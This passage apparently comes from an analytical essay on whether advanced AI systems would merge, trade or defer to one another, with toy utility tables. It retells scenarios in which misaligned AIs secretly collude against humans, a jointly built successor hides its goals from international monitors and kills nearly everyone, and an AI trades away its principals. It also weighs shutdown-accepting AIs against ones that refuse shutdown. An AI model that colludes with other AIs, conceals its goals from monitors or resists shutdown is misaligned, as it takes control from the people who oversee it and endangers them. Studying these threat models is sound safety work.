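A more serious limitation of the model as a guide to mergers is that an agent acting alone spreads its choices according to its probabilities instead of always choosing its favourite outcome. If A could always choose the shared favourite, its utility would be −0.105, which is better than under any pool. The joint gains in the table come from making two erratic agents more consistent. The systems in earlier sections already maximised their utility, so they could gain only by avoiding a fight or finding better uses for their resources.

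### What siblings could do instead

The simplest option for closely related systems is to act independently and rely on their shared aims. This works well if there are many more jobs than systems. Two copies choosing at random among 1,000 jobs will pick the same one 0.1% of the time. As the jobs fill up, the systems need to communicate to divide the work, but they don't need to bargain over how to weight their goals as long as both care about the same results.

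Trade becomes useful if further training has given siblings different skills. A version trained on medical records could exchange its work for that of a version trained on market prices. Each exchange loses some value to haggling, so merging is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be enough exchanges. If haggling uses up 0.001% of each side's total value per exchange and merging would use up 1%, merging loses less value beyond 1,000 exchanges. Siblings that want the same work done don't need to ask for anything in return for doing it.

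One system could also let the other decide everything. The next table compares this arrangement with merging and with an equal division of resources, for two linear systems that each value the other's favourite use at *s*. In this comparison, a merged system would find a hybrid good worth 1 to both, but would have a 1% chance of failing and leaving both with nothing. Permanently guarding a division lowers each side's value by 0.002.

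| Similarity *s* | Merging | Equal division | Deferring (value to the side that defers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.99** | 0.948 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | **0.993** | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9975 | **0.999** |

As the goals become more similar, the best choice changes from merging to dividing and then to deferring. The thresholds depend on the invented costs, and the table favors merging by assuming a perfect hybrid, which may not exist. Deferring is also easier to reverse than merging, because a system that follows its sibling's plans can keep its own resources and stop deferring later.

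But deferring is risky if the systems aren't sure how similar they are. Suppose a system thinks *s* is probably 0.999 but sees a 10% chance that values are fragile and *s* is only 0.05. Deferring is then worth about 0.904 on average, while an equal division is worth about 0.950, because keeping half the resources limits the system's loss if *s* turns out to be low.

Systems that don't trust each other can also make themselves depend on each other. In the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier, the two AIs that form the "corporate merger", Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-1, share an ancestor because Deep-1 is a fine-tuned copy of Agent-2, one of Agent-4's predecessors. Even so, each would betray the other once it could seize power alone. The scenario uses a jointly built enforcer only when one side might become strong enough to win outright.

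### Would AIs still need laws?

Hanson has argued that people should try to carry existing institutions, such as law, into the age of AI. If AIs need laws to keep the peace among themselves, the same laws might protect humans too. Dai thinks merging would defeat this plan, because a single merged agent would have no other AIs to keep the peace with. He adds that humans who survived in comfortable retirement might still lose most of what the future could have offered them.

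Barnett expects law to last longer. Agents with different values and different amounts of power regularly find that courts and trade serve them better than war, and this can be true even for the strongest. A group that coordinates unusually well inside such a system doesn't have to overthrow it.

Even without merging, closely related AIs could weaken Hanson's protection. Siblings with the same goal would have few disputes for a court to settle, so they might not need laws among themselves. AIs with very different goals would need them, but those laws might not cover humans. The participant who compared AIs to colonial powers imagined a Native American who expected to be safe because his people could register as a nation and sign treaties, as European states did with each other. That expectation would have been disastrously wrong. Humans are in a better position under Barnett's forecast, as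 long as they still have enough power or do enough useful work that AIs would lose a lot by excluding them.

### Can a system that accepts human correction join a merger?

Dai also concludes from his forecast that if merging is a competitive advantage, a safety method that prevents an AI from merging will put that AI at a disadvantage, even if it is otherwise just as capable. He points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't.

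Two siblings that answer to the same people could avoid this problem by building a successor that also answers to those people. This is harder if the siblings answer to different companies. If either company can shut down the successor alone, each gains control over assets that used to belong to the other. If both must agree, each company loses the power it had before the merger to shut down its own AI alone. The siblings could still divide tasks or trade while each stayed under its own company's control, which gives people a reason to prefer those arrangements.

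Competition might also put pressure on people's own goals. Ngo suspects that merging depends mostly on how legible a goal is, meaning how easily others can state and check it. Companies can merge fairly easily because they more or less agree to maximise shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite countries when people treated each country's interests as those of its rulers. If a small council were deciding the future of AI, a dictator could join in return for a seat, while a democracy might be deeply divided about giving its current leader so much power.

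Humans, or AIs acting for them, might therefore rush to adopt simple goals before they understand what they want, so that they can join the winning coalition. Ngo is somewhat hopeful that this won't happen, because most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they share a reason to resist the pressure, and because powerful agents might agree to devote some resources to the values of their weaker predecessors. Another participant thinks an AI wouldn't need a complicated goal to serve people, because it could keep them alive and return the resources later. That goal is short enough to include in a merger, but somebody in the negotiations would have to insist on it.

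### People outside the deal

A merged system has no reason to give up anything for outsiders whose goals it gives zero weight. Suppose it can choose between a plan worth 100 to each of the two systems that formed it and 0 to humans, and another worth 99.9 to each system and 100 to humans. It chooses the first if it gives human goals no weight, but a weight of just over 0.1% would be enough to make it choose the second.

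Merging with a sibling wouldn't correct this. In the railway example, the merged system avoided the crash because human values had half the weight. If two copies of the faulty AI merged instead, their successor would still rate the crash highest, because both copies do. A merger can moderate an error that only one of the systems has, but copies of one model are likely to have many of the same errors.

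*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional merger between two AIs that gives no weight to human interests. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American system Agent-5 and the Chinese system DeepCent-2 have goals their developers didn't intend. Their goals differ somewhat, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans. After encouraging an arms race, they propose to end it with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace the chips that run Agent-5. They can confirm that the new system is running, but they can't verify its goals. It actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

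In the story, the gradual handover also discourages cheating. A side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Once most machines run the successor, they will also search for any data centres their former owner has hidden. This protects the AIs only if the successor reliably follows the treaty, and *AI 2027* assumes that the AIs already know how to build one that does.

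Gatlen finds the deal implausible because Agent-5 is so much stronger than DeepCent-2 and negotiating would be difficult. In Fearon's model, even very unequal sides can reach a bargain as long as fighting would damage both, but the weaker side should expect a small share.

Some humans do better in the AI Futures Project version, because one of the three AIs negotiating, Elara-3, represents the United States and its allies, who get a quarter of space. Leaders elsewhere also accept the enforcer, partly because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and partly because the main alternative is war. China's leaders believe Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, is acting for them, and find out too late that it has traded them away for half of the universe.
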